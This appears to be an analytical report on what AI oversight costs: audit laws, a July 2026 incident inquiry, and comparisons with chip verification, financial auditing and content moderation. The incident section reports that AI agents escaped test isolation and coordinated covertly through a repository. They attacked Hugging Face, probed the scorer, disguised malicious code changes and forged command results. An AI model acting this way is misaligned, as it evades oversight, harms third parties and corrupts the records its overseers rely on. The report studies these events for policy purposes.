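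A compliance audit is limited because developers write their own safety frameworks, and the auditor will mostly check whether a developer did what its framework promised. A vague framework is easier to satisfy and cheaper to audit, so a low audit bill could reflect weak promises.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The SB 813 framework is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

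In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to show that the systems meet its standards before they go on the market. Legislators delayed these duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, in a package of amendments called the 2026 Omnibus (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which a voluntary code of practice spells out.

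| Rule | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above both thresholds | Compulsory yearly audit | Audits from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Assessment by an independent organisation | In effect January 1, 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Enrolment with the state | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Proof of conformity before sale | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
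| White House accord | Six technology companies | External auditor, internal controls | Signed September 29, 2026; not enforceable |

Only the Illinois law requires developers to pay an outside auditor every year, so in the short run these rules will probably add little to the oversight share. The EU duty could cost more in total because it applies to each high-risk system, and many companies build such systems on the same few models.

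The EU duty may also have to change form. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, whereas agents adapt and act over long periods. They find that the Act's occasional oversight leaves regulators poorly equipped to watch agents and intervene in what they do. If regulators responded by requiring continuous monitoring, the cost would grow with the number of tasks instead of the number of systems. In the formula for oversight cost, the duty would move from *g* to *b*(*k*), the cost of watching the steps of a task, and its share would no longer shrink as deployment grows.

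Official cost estimates are scarce. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (August 2025) reported a forecast, based on an earlier version of the bill, of $5 million to $10 million a year for the agency that would run the auditor registry. If the agency recovered all of this from 50 registered auditors, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year and presumably pass the cost on to clients.

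The same committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), described that bill's costs to the state's Department of Justice as "unknown, potentially significant." The bill would have given certified developers some protection in court, so this estimate has little bearing on the law that Newsom signed. Neither estimate covers what developers will pay their auditors.

### The Hugging Face inquiry as an audit

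The most detailed public record of an outside examination of an AI developer comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Two members of METR and a member of Redwood Research under contract to METR studied how OpenAI's agents had behaved. They published their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the same day OpenAI published its own. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings.

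The agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a software repository. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. If all three had worked full time from the first visit on July 29 to publication on August 26, their labour would have come to about 500 hours, or $200,000 at the $400 an hour assumed above. Even on that generous count of hours, computing made up two thirds of the cost, whereas auditing is usually pictured as labour that machines can't replace. Falling token prices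 could therefore make such inquiries much cheaper.

The investigators needed the computing because the record was so large. It included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was three million tokens, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 195,000 hours, or nearly 100 working years, to read them all. Software could in principle process the same text in about ten minutes at the final rate limit OpenAI gave the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute.

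The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, and METR reports several problems with the results. One of these analysis agents missed a large part of the data when it drew a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one attacker gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-looking description, the analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

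GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but doubts it would have caught any.

The investigators' time was still the bottleneck. The analysis agents searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over 1,000 pages. For three of the twelve, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis, and cheaper tokens would not have changed that.

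Some of the evidence was also false. Agents had learned to fake the results of commands, and at least 96 transcripts, over 7%, contained such forgeries. The first search for deception missed them. All the forgeries METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but an auditor who can't trust the log has to spend time working out which parts are reliable.

The best part of the method was a test of whether OpenAI had handed over enough transcripts. After the second visit, the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had selected. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

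It then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple text search. The investigators already had some of them. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged set. With one miss in 100, they could say with 95% confidence that the agents missing from the set wrote less than 5% of messages. An auditor could run this test at about the same cost whether the message board had 70,000 entries or 70 million.

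OpenAI kept much control over the process. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the main model involved. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would want these questions answered, so a full audit would have cost more.

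Even the victim of an attack can be blocked from using AI models to investigate it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events because other providers' guardrails failed to distinguish its investigators from attackers. METR ran into similar blocks until OpenAI switched them off.

The cost of inquiries depends on the number and size of incidents, unlike that of yearly audits, which depends on the number of developers. The Decoder reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse training data. At $600,000 each, 44 inquiries would cost about $26 million, less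 than 0.1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the third quarter of 2026.

This cost may not shrink as a share, however. If one task in a billion leads to an inquiry of that price, the expected cost is 0.06 cents per task at any volume. That is a negligible 0.06% of a $1 task, but if the task gets 100 times cheaper and inquiries don't, they make up about 6% of the combined cost.

### Pauses, delays and diverted engineers

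OpenAI's larger costs do not appear in any audit budget, and OpenAI gives no figure for them. It reports that teams from across the company worked on the response with outside lawyers. It rebuilt the compromised computing cluster and reviewed millions of transcripts from past training and test runs for signs of misbehaviour. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it.

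Under a strict definition, only part of this work counts as oversight cost. Reviewing old transcripts counts because it is checking, but rebuilding a cluster is repair. A finance department would probably record both as research or security. If a developer moved 200 engineers to such work for three months, at $500,000 a year each, it would cost $25 million, five times as much as the hypothetical audit.

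Idle computing can cost even more. If a paused training run had been using $10 million worth of computing a day, two weeks of idleness would cost $140 million. The loss is much smaller if the company can use the machines to serve customers in the meantime, which is likely when computing is scarce.

Unlike an audit fee, the cost of a delayed release grows with the business. Suppose a new model brings in extra sales at a steady rate for a year, until its successor arrives on a fixed date. A two-week delay would lose 3.8% of those extra sales, whether they are worth $10 million or $10 billion. The METR inquiry took four weeks from first visit to publication, and holding a release for that long would lose 7.7%. If audits hold up releases, the delay may cost a large developer hundreds of times as much as the fee.

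The Illinois audit is yearly and doesn't have to hold up anything, but other proposals would delay releases. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI models to aircraft. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models, and the authorities to block or reverse the release of those that fail. Time spent fixing a model that fails should be attributed to the fault, but time a sound model spends waiting for a tester is due entirely to oversight.

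Stopping early can also cost much less than stopping late. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to agents in the same cybersecurity test, which were already using the repository as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. A halt in June might not have prevented it, since the agents later used a different vulnerability, but pausing one test would have cost far less than what OpenAI did in July.

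*Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the developer all year, could shorten delays. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to take them on. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators spent much of their first two visits finding out what data existed and how OpenAI had selected it, which a resident team would already know. Four evaluators per developer at $500,000 a year each would cost $2 million, and more customers wouldn't require more evaluators. But evaluators who share an office with the engineers they assess may become reluctant to embarrass them.

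### Public budgets and the assurance market

Governments have their own evaluators, but these evaluators' budgets have not grown as fast as the industry. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and by 2025 the institute described its funding as £66 million a year, about $88 million. If the budget has not changed since, it has shrunk relative to the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as follows.

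| | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $17.7 billion | $108 billion |
| British institute's budget | $88 million | $88 million (assumed) |
| Budget relative to revenue | 0.50% | 0.08% |

The institute would have needed about $540 million a year to keep its 2025 ratio. The ratio measures only the share spent, and only roughly, because the institute also does research and the two companies are not the whole industry. A public evaluator that tests a few models a year may not need six times the money just because those models have six times the sales. It does need more if each test gets longer and more expensive, as tests of the best models have.

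The American counterpart is smaller. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The Hugging Face investigators used computing worth 4% of that sum over six days. In 2024, the European Commission planned for its AI Office to have more than 140 staff, who would have many tasks besides testing models.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. They base this on staffing in sectors such as nuclear safety and the life sciences, and call it a rough first approximation. They expect the need to rise with the industry's size, risk and concentration, but concede that size is an imperfect guide to how many audits an industry needs. Gardhouse and colleagues (2026) say governments are struggling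 to pay for the expertise that AI agents require.

The private supply of AI assurance, meaning services for testing and certifying AI systems, is growing, but probably more slowly than AI itself. In November 2024, the British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, which together added just over £1 billion to the economy. It thought that figure could reach £6.5 billion by 2035, or growth of about 18% a year. The forecast is old, covers one country and describes only a possibility. If it came true while spending on AI grew faster than 18% a year, bought-in assurance would become a smaller share of the total. The leading developers grew at many times that rate over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

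### Public or private auditors

A company that picks and pays its auditor can also replace an auditor who finds too much. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose their auditors, and many reports put emissions just below the legal limit when they were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it didn't, and the factories cut their pollution.

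The auditors in that experiment were still private firms. The improvement came from changing who chose, paid and checked them, so it doesn't show that the state has to do the auditing itself. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe.

Refusing payment isn't enough to remove an auditor's conflict of interest. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it acknowledges that its investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for access still have a reason to avoid offending it, and only a legal right of access would remove that reason.

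Stein and colleagues studied when public bodies do the work in nine American auditing regimes. The government was more involved where the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could be badly hurt. In aviation, public bodies are closely involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government oversees the auditors.

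Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part in tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private auditors, under public supervision, check company governance and security and run tests through the ordinary interface. This division seems sensible, but their study describes who audits in each industry and doesn't measure which arrangement catches more faults.

Public auditors may struggle to match the industry's salaries or hire quickly, and their budgets depend on politics. If there is only one public tester, a long queue could cause expensive delays. Private auditors can expand faster, but a state that relies on them still has to supervise them. AB 1405 creates a registry for this purpose, and SB 813 requires the assessing organisations to remain independent of the companies they assess.

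Another objection to both kinds of auditor is that fixed costs favour large firms. A $5 million audit that costs a giant 0.01% of its revenue could take a tenth of the profit of a developer that earns a 10% margin on $500 million in revenue. Thresholds like the one in Illinois protect companies below them but create a jump in costs for those that cross them. A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in sales and, at that price, a $5 million audit bill. Because the law counts affiliates' revenue, a large company can't avoid the duty by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

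Stein and colleagues suggest funding public evaluation with a mix of public money and industry fees. If the fee were 0.05% of revenue, the small developer would pay $250,000 and the developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay $25 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would together have paid about $54 million a year at their third-quarter 2026 revenue. Such a fee would remove most of the disadvantage for small firms. It would also keep the share of revenue spent on this kind of oversight constant as the industry grows, whether or not the evaluators needed the extra money.

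## What happened in chip design, financial auditing and content moderation

AI oversight is too new to have a ten-year record of costs. Chip makers, company auditors and social networks have been checking a growing volume of work for much longer, and they have published some of their costs. All three automated some of their checking, but checking's share of total costs rose in some cases and fell in others.

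### Verifying a chip's design

Before a company manufactures a new chip, engineers check that the design meets its specification, a process called *design verification*. They simulate the design, prove some parts correct mathematically, and run software on a model of it built from reprogrammable hardware. If they miss a serious mistake, the company has to correct the design and pay for another manufacturing run, known as a respin.

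The longest record comes from a series of surveys. Far West Research ran the first in 2007, and the Wilson Research Group has run one about every two years since 2010. Siemens, which commissions and publishes the surveys, also sells verification software, so it benefits when verification looks like a large problem. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, from Siemens's training site Verification Academy, explains that Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers but excluded its account team's customers from the survey list.

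The table's figures for the share of project time come from Siemens' *Part 5* on the 2012 survey, Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2014 survey, SemiWiki for 2016, Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2018 survey and Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). First-silicon success means the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The figures for first-silicon success come from Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* up to 2020, Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* for 2022 and 2024, and Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

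| Survey | Project time spent on verification | Verification engineers per design engineer | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 49% | about 0.6 | |
| 2010 | 56% | | 30% to 33% |
| 2012 | 56% | about 1 | 30% to 33% |
| 2014 | 57% | slightly above 1 | 30% to 33% |
| 2016 | 55% | | 30% to 33% |
| 2018 | 53% | slightly above 1 | 26% |
| 2020 | | | 32% |
| 2022 | | about 1 | 24% |
| 2024 | | | 14% |
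| 2026 | roughly half | | 5% |

The 2007 ratio of verification engineers to design engineers is calculated from growth rates. According to Siemens' *Part 8* on the 2022 survey, the peak number of design engineers on a project grew by 2.7% a year from 2007 to 2022, and the number of verification engineers grew by 6.2% a year. At those rates the ratio rose by 65% over the 15 years, so if it was one in 2022, it was about 0.6 in 2007.

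Verification teams grew by almost 13% a year until 2014, which accounts for nearly all of that rise, and then levelled off. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who writes the reports, takes the fast growth as a sign that companies had underestimated how much verification they needed. Makers of automotive chips caught up later. Foster (2022) reports that between 2016 and 2020 their demand for verification engineers grew by 13% a year and for design engineers by 6%, which brought them close to one-to-one as well. Teams that design processors often have five verification engineers per designer.

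Verification's share of a chip project also depends on whether it is measured in working time or calendar time. In 2022, design engineers spent 49% of their time on verification. If a project has equal numbers of design and verification engineers, and the verification engineers do nothing else, verification takes up about 75% of the working time, compared with roughly half of the calendar time. Writing in 2013 about the 2012 survey, Foster complained that nearly every paper on the subject opened by claiming, without a credible source, that verification took 70% of the effort, and that this biased the answers people gave. The 75% estimate is close to that figure, but the people surveyed had presumably read those papers, which may have biased their answers.

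Engineers had plenty of automation. Foster notes that chips kept growing at the pace of Moore's law. If designs doubled in size every two years, they grew about 180-fold from 2007 to 2022, while verification teams grew 2.5-fold and design teams 1.5-fold. Each verification engineer then covered over 70 times as many transistors by 2022, and each design engineer about 120 times as many. Productivity rose by about 33% a year in verification and 38% in design. The cost disease requires only that productivity grow more slowly in one job than in another. Here that difference raised verification's share of the staff, even though verification was one of the fastest-improving jobs in the economy.

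Transistors per engineer may overstate the productivity of both groups. Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* puts the complexity of verification at roughly the square of the complexity of the design. A 180-fold increase in size would then make verification over 30,000 times as complex. Better tools are unlikely to have made up for all of that increase, so engineers are probably checking a smaller share of what their chips can do.

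The success rates fit this explanation. Verification still takes about half of the project, but far fewer chips work the first time. In the terms used for AI oversight, the share spent on verification stayed flat while the share required appears to have risen.

The fall is hard to interpret for three reasons. From 2024, the survey recruited people through a sample provider instead of industry lists, and Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against directly comparing results from before and after the change, though the 2024 report itself still describes sampling from industry lists. The drop from 14% to 5% came after the change, but only 320 of the 604 people surveyed in 2026 worked on this type of chip, and many respondents worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Companies now also accept respins.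 Frank Schirrmeister of the software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chip makers plan for as many as four.

Part of the cause may be that companies are making more versions of their chips. Matt Graham of Cadence, another software supplier, described companies that used to make one chip every 18 months and now make four or five a year without hiring to match. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* adds that chips increasingly fail where separately verified parts meet, such as when firmware, power management and security functions interact in real use.

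AI has not yet reversed the trend. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* found that 83% of respondents used AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects, but only 9% had integrated it broadly. They mainly used it to debug, write tests and analyse which behaviours the tests cover. Debugging already took 44% of verification engineers' time in 2018, up from 39% in 2016. A tool that writes more tests also produces more failures for someone to explain, much as a monitor produces alerts for someone to investigate.

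Engineers verify a chip design once, however many copies the factory makes, and the surveys compare that work with design work. The closest AI equivalent is therefore the cost of evaluation as a share of the cost of developing a model. The surveys have little bearing on the cost of monitoring a model already in use.

### Testing the finished chips

Any copy of a chip may have physical flaws, so factories also test the finished chips. A machine sends signals into the chip's pins and compares the output with the correct result. The cost of testing grows with the number of chips made, and in the late 1990s the industry expected it to become unmanageable.

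*The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, the American industry's joint forecast, gave these figures in 1997 for high-performance testers and newly introduced microprocessors. The last row is calculated from the roadmap's forecast that pin counts would grow by 10.5% a year.

| | 1997 | 2001 | 2006 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable cost per transistor, in millionths of a cent | 3,000 | 1,000 | 255 | 49 |
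| Tester cost per pin | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of a whole tester, 1997 = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A graph from the same period compared the cost of making a transistor with the cost of the equipment to test it, on a scale that ran to 2015. If those trends continued, testing a transistor would eventually cost more than making it. According to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), the forecast assumed that the cost of a tester per pin would stay constant and that the time to test a chip would increase with the number of transistors.

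Under these assumptions, the cost of testing a transistor never falls, while the cost of making one was falling by 24% a year. At that rate, if testing starts at a tenth of the cost of manufacturing, it becomes the larger cost after a little over eight years.

By 2001 the trend had already started to change, as testers got cheaper, factories tested several chips at once, and tests got shorter. The 2001 roadmap also notes that the graph described high-end microprocessors and that people had wrongly applied it to the whole market. Testing equipment was still a small expense in 2021. The trade association SEMI put its worldwide sales that year at about $7.8 billion, when chip sales were about $556 billion, so chip makers spent about 1.4% of their revenue on it. That figure leaves out operators, floor space and electricity, but it is far below half the cost of a chip.

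Much of this improvement came from test circuits inside the chip. Designers can link a chip's storage cells into long chains, called scan chains, so that a tester can set the chip to any state and read out the result through a few pins. With *built-in self-test*, the chip also generates its own test patterns and compresses the responses into a short signature, which the tester compares with the correct one. Different blocks can test themselves at the same time, so a bigger chip doesn't necessarily take longer to test.

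The tester can then be much simpler. At the 2001 roadmap's prices, a 512-pin tester for high-performance chips cost $1.6 million to $3.5 million, while one for chips with built-in test features cost $0.2 million to $0.7 million. Software could also generate much of the test content, which had taken tens of person-years to write by hand for a complex chip.

Built-in test circuits also solved a timing problem. Chip speeds were improving by 30% a year but tester accuracy by only 12%, so external testers couldn't time the signals precisely enough and had begun to reject good chips. A built-in test circuit is made of the same transistors as the rest of the chip, so it gets faster and cheaper whenever the chip does. This keeps the price of a test constant relative to the price of the chip.

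Built-in self-test was already decades old, but in 1997 it was still rare outside memory chips, and designers had resisted giving up space and effort to help the test department. They accepted it when testing without it became too expensive. Analog and radio circuits lagged because nobody had good built-in tests for them, and in some parts of the market testing still made up more than 70% of manufacturing cost in 2001.

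Chip testing relies on a *fault model*, a list of ways in which a circuit can fail. The most common one assumes that a single connection is stuck at 0 or 1. Engineers can list every such fault, calculate the right output for each test, and report the percentage of faults that their tests would catch. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, and much of its work has no single right output that could be calculated in advance.

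### Auditing company accounts

Financial auditors check records that clients already keep for their own use. Audit fees are public for companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so auditing is the best documented of the three sectors. The figures below come from Audit Analytics' *Audit Fee Trends 2003-2022* (2023).

| Fiscal year | Audit fees | Companies' revenue | Fees per $1 million of revenue |
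|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $7.5 billion | $15.5 trillion | $487 |
| 2004 | $11.9 billion | $18.2 trillion | $656 |
| 2006 | $14.4 billion | $20.1 trillion | $714 |
| 2010 | $12.5 billion | $20.7 trillion | $602 |
| 2013 | $13.7 billion | $24.5 trillion | $557 |
| 2015 | $14.0 billion | $21.4 trillion | $653 |
| 2020 | $15.9 billion | $22.9 trillion | $694 |
| 2022 | $16.8 billion | $29.4 trillion | $574 |

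The jump after 2003 came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, such as the rule that one person can't both approve and make a payment. At larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

Audit Analytics' *Twenty-Year Review of Audit & Non-Audit Fee Trends* (2022), which covers a slightly different set of companies, shows total audit fees doubling from $5.5 billion in fiscal 2002 to $11.1 billion in 2004. Fees had already risen 27% in 2003, before most of the work on controls began, so the share before the law was probably below $487 per million.

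After 2006, audit fees gradually declined as a share of revenue, with interruptions. From 2006 to 2022, total fees grew by 17% and total revenue by 46%. The number of companies fell by a third, while the average company's revenue rose from $1.8 billion to $4.0 billion and its audit fee from $1.3 million to $2.3 million. Much of the decline therefore reflects the increase in average company size rather than lower audit prices.

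The interruptions also came more from changes in revenue than from changes in auditing. Between 2013 and 2015, audit fees as a share of revenue rose by 17%, but fees grew by only 2% while the revenue of the companies in the data fell by 13%. The share rose again in 2020, when the pandemic cut revenue. If an AI company's sales dropped in a recession, its oversight share would rise in the same way even if it did no more checking.

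Audit fees per company kept rising, partly because regulators kept asking auditors to do more. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, public companies attributed their higher fees in 2014 mainly to extra reviews of manual controls, which auditors added after inspections by their regulator. The companies estimated they paid $249 an hour. At that rate, the average audit fee of $1.68 million in 2014 paid for about 6,700 hours.

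Smaller companies pay a much larger share of their revenue for audits. FERF's *Audit Fees Stable, But One-Third of Finance Leaders Are Questioning the Value*, from a research foundation for finance executives, puts fees in the 2024 audit cycle at 0.116% of revenue for companies with $1 billion to $5 billion in sales and 0.057% for larger ones. The gap is far wider when the smallest companies are included. In 2022, clients of the large firm EY paid $462 per million dollars of revenue, or 0.046%, while clients of the much smaller EisnerAmper paid almost $16,000, or 1.6%.

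Lawmakers and regulators responded to complaints about this burden by requiring less oversight of small companies, which lowered their costs. A 2012 law exempted newly listed companies from needing an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, and in 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to hundreds more companies with less than $100 million in revenue.

Data analytics has changed how auditors work more than what they charge. Software can check every entry in a ledger, where auditors used to check a sample, but someone has to investigate the unusual entries it finds. *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk, 2022) studied the 36 largest American audit firms, using employees' CVs to measure each firm's investment in AI. A typical difference in investment (one standard deviation) was associated with 5% fewer clients having to correct their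 published accounts and with fees about 1% lower. Firms that invested more employed about 7% fewer accountants four years later.

These are correlations, and well-run firms may invest more in everything. If they reflect the effect of AI, auditors saved labour and passed little of the saving on to clients. A company that buys oversight could therefore have the same oversight share even though checking costs its provider less. Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) puts total fees at a record $18.7 billion in fiscal 2025, from the smallest number of companies in its 20-year series.

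The comparison between financial auditing and AI monitoring is weakest on which errors matter. Auditors look for material errors, those large enough to mislead investors, and a common rule of thumb sets the threshold at about 5% of profit before tax. That is $500,000 for a company with $10 million in profit and $500 million for one with $10 billion. Because the tolerated error grows with the company, the sample auditors check hardly has to grow. Society is unlikely to tolerate a thousand times as much harm from a large AI developer just because it has a thousand times the revenue of a small one.

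### Moderating what users post

Social networks check posts, images and videos against their rules and remove or restrict some of them. The volume is enormous, and when the large companies built up their moderation teams, no general law set how much of it they had to review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has disclosed rounded figures for staff and spending on "safety and security" at irregular intervals. This category is broader than moderation, and in 2018 only about half of the staff in it reviewed content.

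| | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People working on safety and security | 10,000 | over 30,000 | 40,000 | about 40,000 |
| Revenue | $40.7 billion | $55.8 billion | $117.9 billion | $134.9 billion |
| People per $1 billion of revenue | 250 | 540 | 340 | 300 |
| Spending on safety and security | | | over $5 billion | about $5 billion |
| Spending as a share of revenue | | | 4.2% | 3.7% |

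Meta tripled the staff in about a year, after an outcry over Russian interference in the 2016 US election and over hate speech in Myanmar. Relative to revenue, staff numbers more than doubled, then fell by almost half by 2023. By early 2025, Meta put its spending over the previous decade at more than $30 billion. Its revenue from 2016 to 2024 was about $815 billion, so the spending was just under 4% of revenue over the long run. Meta's disclosures aren't detailed enough to show how spending changed from year to year.

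The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to record each restriction they place on content in a public database, and to state whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 156 million of these records in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2024). Across platforms, software both detected and decided on most rule-breaking content, but X (formerly Twitter) reported relying only on people. TikTok made over 350 times as many decisions per user as X.

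These differences are a reason to be cautious about the data. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci compared 353 million records with the platforms' transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. TikTok has since said that automation removes over 85% of the content it takes down worldwide.

Even an accurate figure for the share of decisions handled by software is a poor guide to its share of the cost. Suppose software handles 95% of a platform's million decisions at a tenth of a cent each, and people handle the rest in one minute each at $20 an hour. The software costs $950 and the people cost nearly $17,000, about 95% of the total. If software handled 98% of the decisions instead, the total cost would fall by more than half.

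It is hard to tell whether Meta's lower ratio of staff to revenue before 2025 came from cheaper checking or less checking. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would check less. It ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and limited proactive scans to illegal content and serious harms such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For milder violations, it would wait for a user to complain. It also raised the confidence its software needed before removing a post. Meta said it made these changes because it was making too many mistakes. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong.

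Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 shows some of the effects. Mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half. Removals of all kinds worldwide fell by about a third from the previous quarter, by *WIRED*'s count. Meta also measures *prevalence*, the fraction of views that go to rule-breaking content, by having reviewers label a random sample of what users see. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, and the prevalence of bullying rose slightly.

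A rough calculation can help show whether mistakes fell because checking improved or because there was less of it. Of every 100 removals before the change, 10 to 20 were mistakes and 80 to 90 were correct. Afterwards there were 67 removals, of which 5 to 10 were mistakes and 57 to 62 were correct. Correct removals therefore fell by about 30%. These figures are approximate because the calculation mixes American and worldwide data and includes spam with everything else. But the prevalence of violent content rose, which should not have happened if correct removals had fallen because users were behaving better.

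So Meta made fewer mistakes mainly by acting less often. People who think it had been censoring harmless posts can reasonably call that an improvement, but it didn't make moderation more efficient. Meta's spending totals are too rounded to show how much money it saved. Without the prevalence samples, outsiders would have seen only that removals and mistakes fell, and might have concluded that the checking had improved.

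A late check is more useful in content moderation than in AI oversight. A post does most of its harm as more people see it, so removing it after 100 views can prevent most of the damage if it would have reached a million. Platforms can therefore leave much of their content unchecked until someone complains. But if an AI agent sends money to a thief or deletes a database, a complaint the next day may come too late.

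### Why some shares rose and others fell

| | Checking relative to production | Redesign for checking | What made the work grow | Did law fix the amount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip verification | Rose until about 2014, then flat, with more failures since 2020 | Partial | Complexity of each design | Mostly no |
| Chip testing | Stayed far below the forecast | Extensive | Number of chips and transistors | No |
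| Financial auditing | Jumped from 2003 to 2006, then fell by a fifth | Records built for checking | Number and size of companies, new rules | Yes, per company |
| Content moderation | Staff per dollar of revenue rose until about 2018, then fell | Little | Number of posts | Reporting, but little on coverage |

Every row has plenty of automation, so automation alone doesn't explain the pattern. Chip testing is the clearest case where the cost share stayed low even though every unit was checked. It is also where engineers changed the product most, giving up part of the chip to make the rest easy to examine.

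Some of that saving comes only from how costs are classified. If test circuits take up 3% of a chip that costs $20 to make, they add about 60 cents to its production cost and nothing to the testing budget. Requiring an AI agent to write a machine-checkable proof of its answer also shifts cost to production, since the extra tokens are counted there. The shift is worthwhile when 60 cents of circuitry replaces several dollars of testing, but the fall in oversight's share of costs will overstate the saving.

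In 1997, the complexity of chip designs was growing by 58% a year and designers' productivity by 21%, which implied that teams would have to grow by 30% a year. The roadmap proposed reusing finished blocks, with a target of 90% reuse by 2012. Teams later grew far more slowly than 30% a year, and Siemens finds that projects that assemble already verified blocks tend to spend very little time on verification. But engineers still have to check how the blocks work together, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of blocks, from 45 pairs for ten blocks to 4,950 for a hundred.

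Growth in complexity therefore adds more checking work than growth in volume. An auditor's sample barely changes when a company doubles its sales of the same goods, but engineers have new behaviour to verify when a chip gains a second kind of processor, even if the company sells no more chips. The share of revenue spent on checking can still fall if revenue grows faster than complexity, even though each more complex version takes more work to check.

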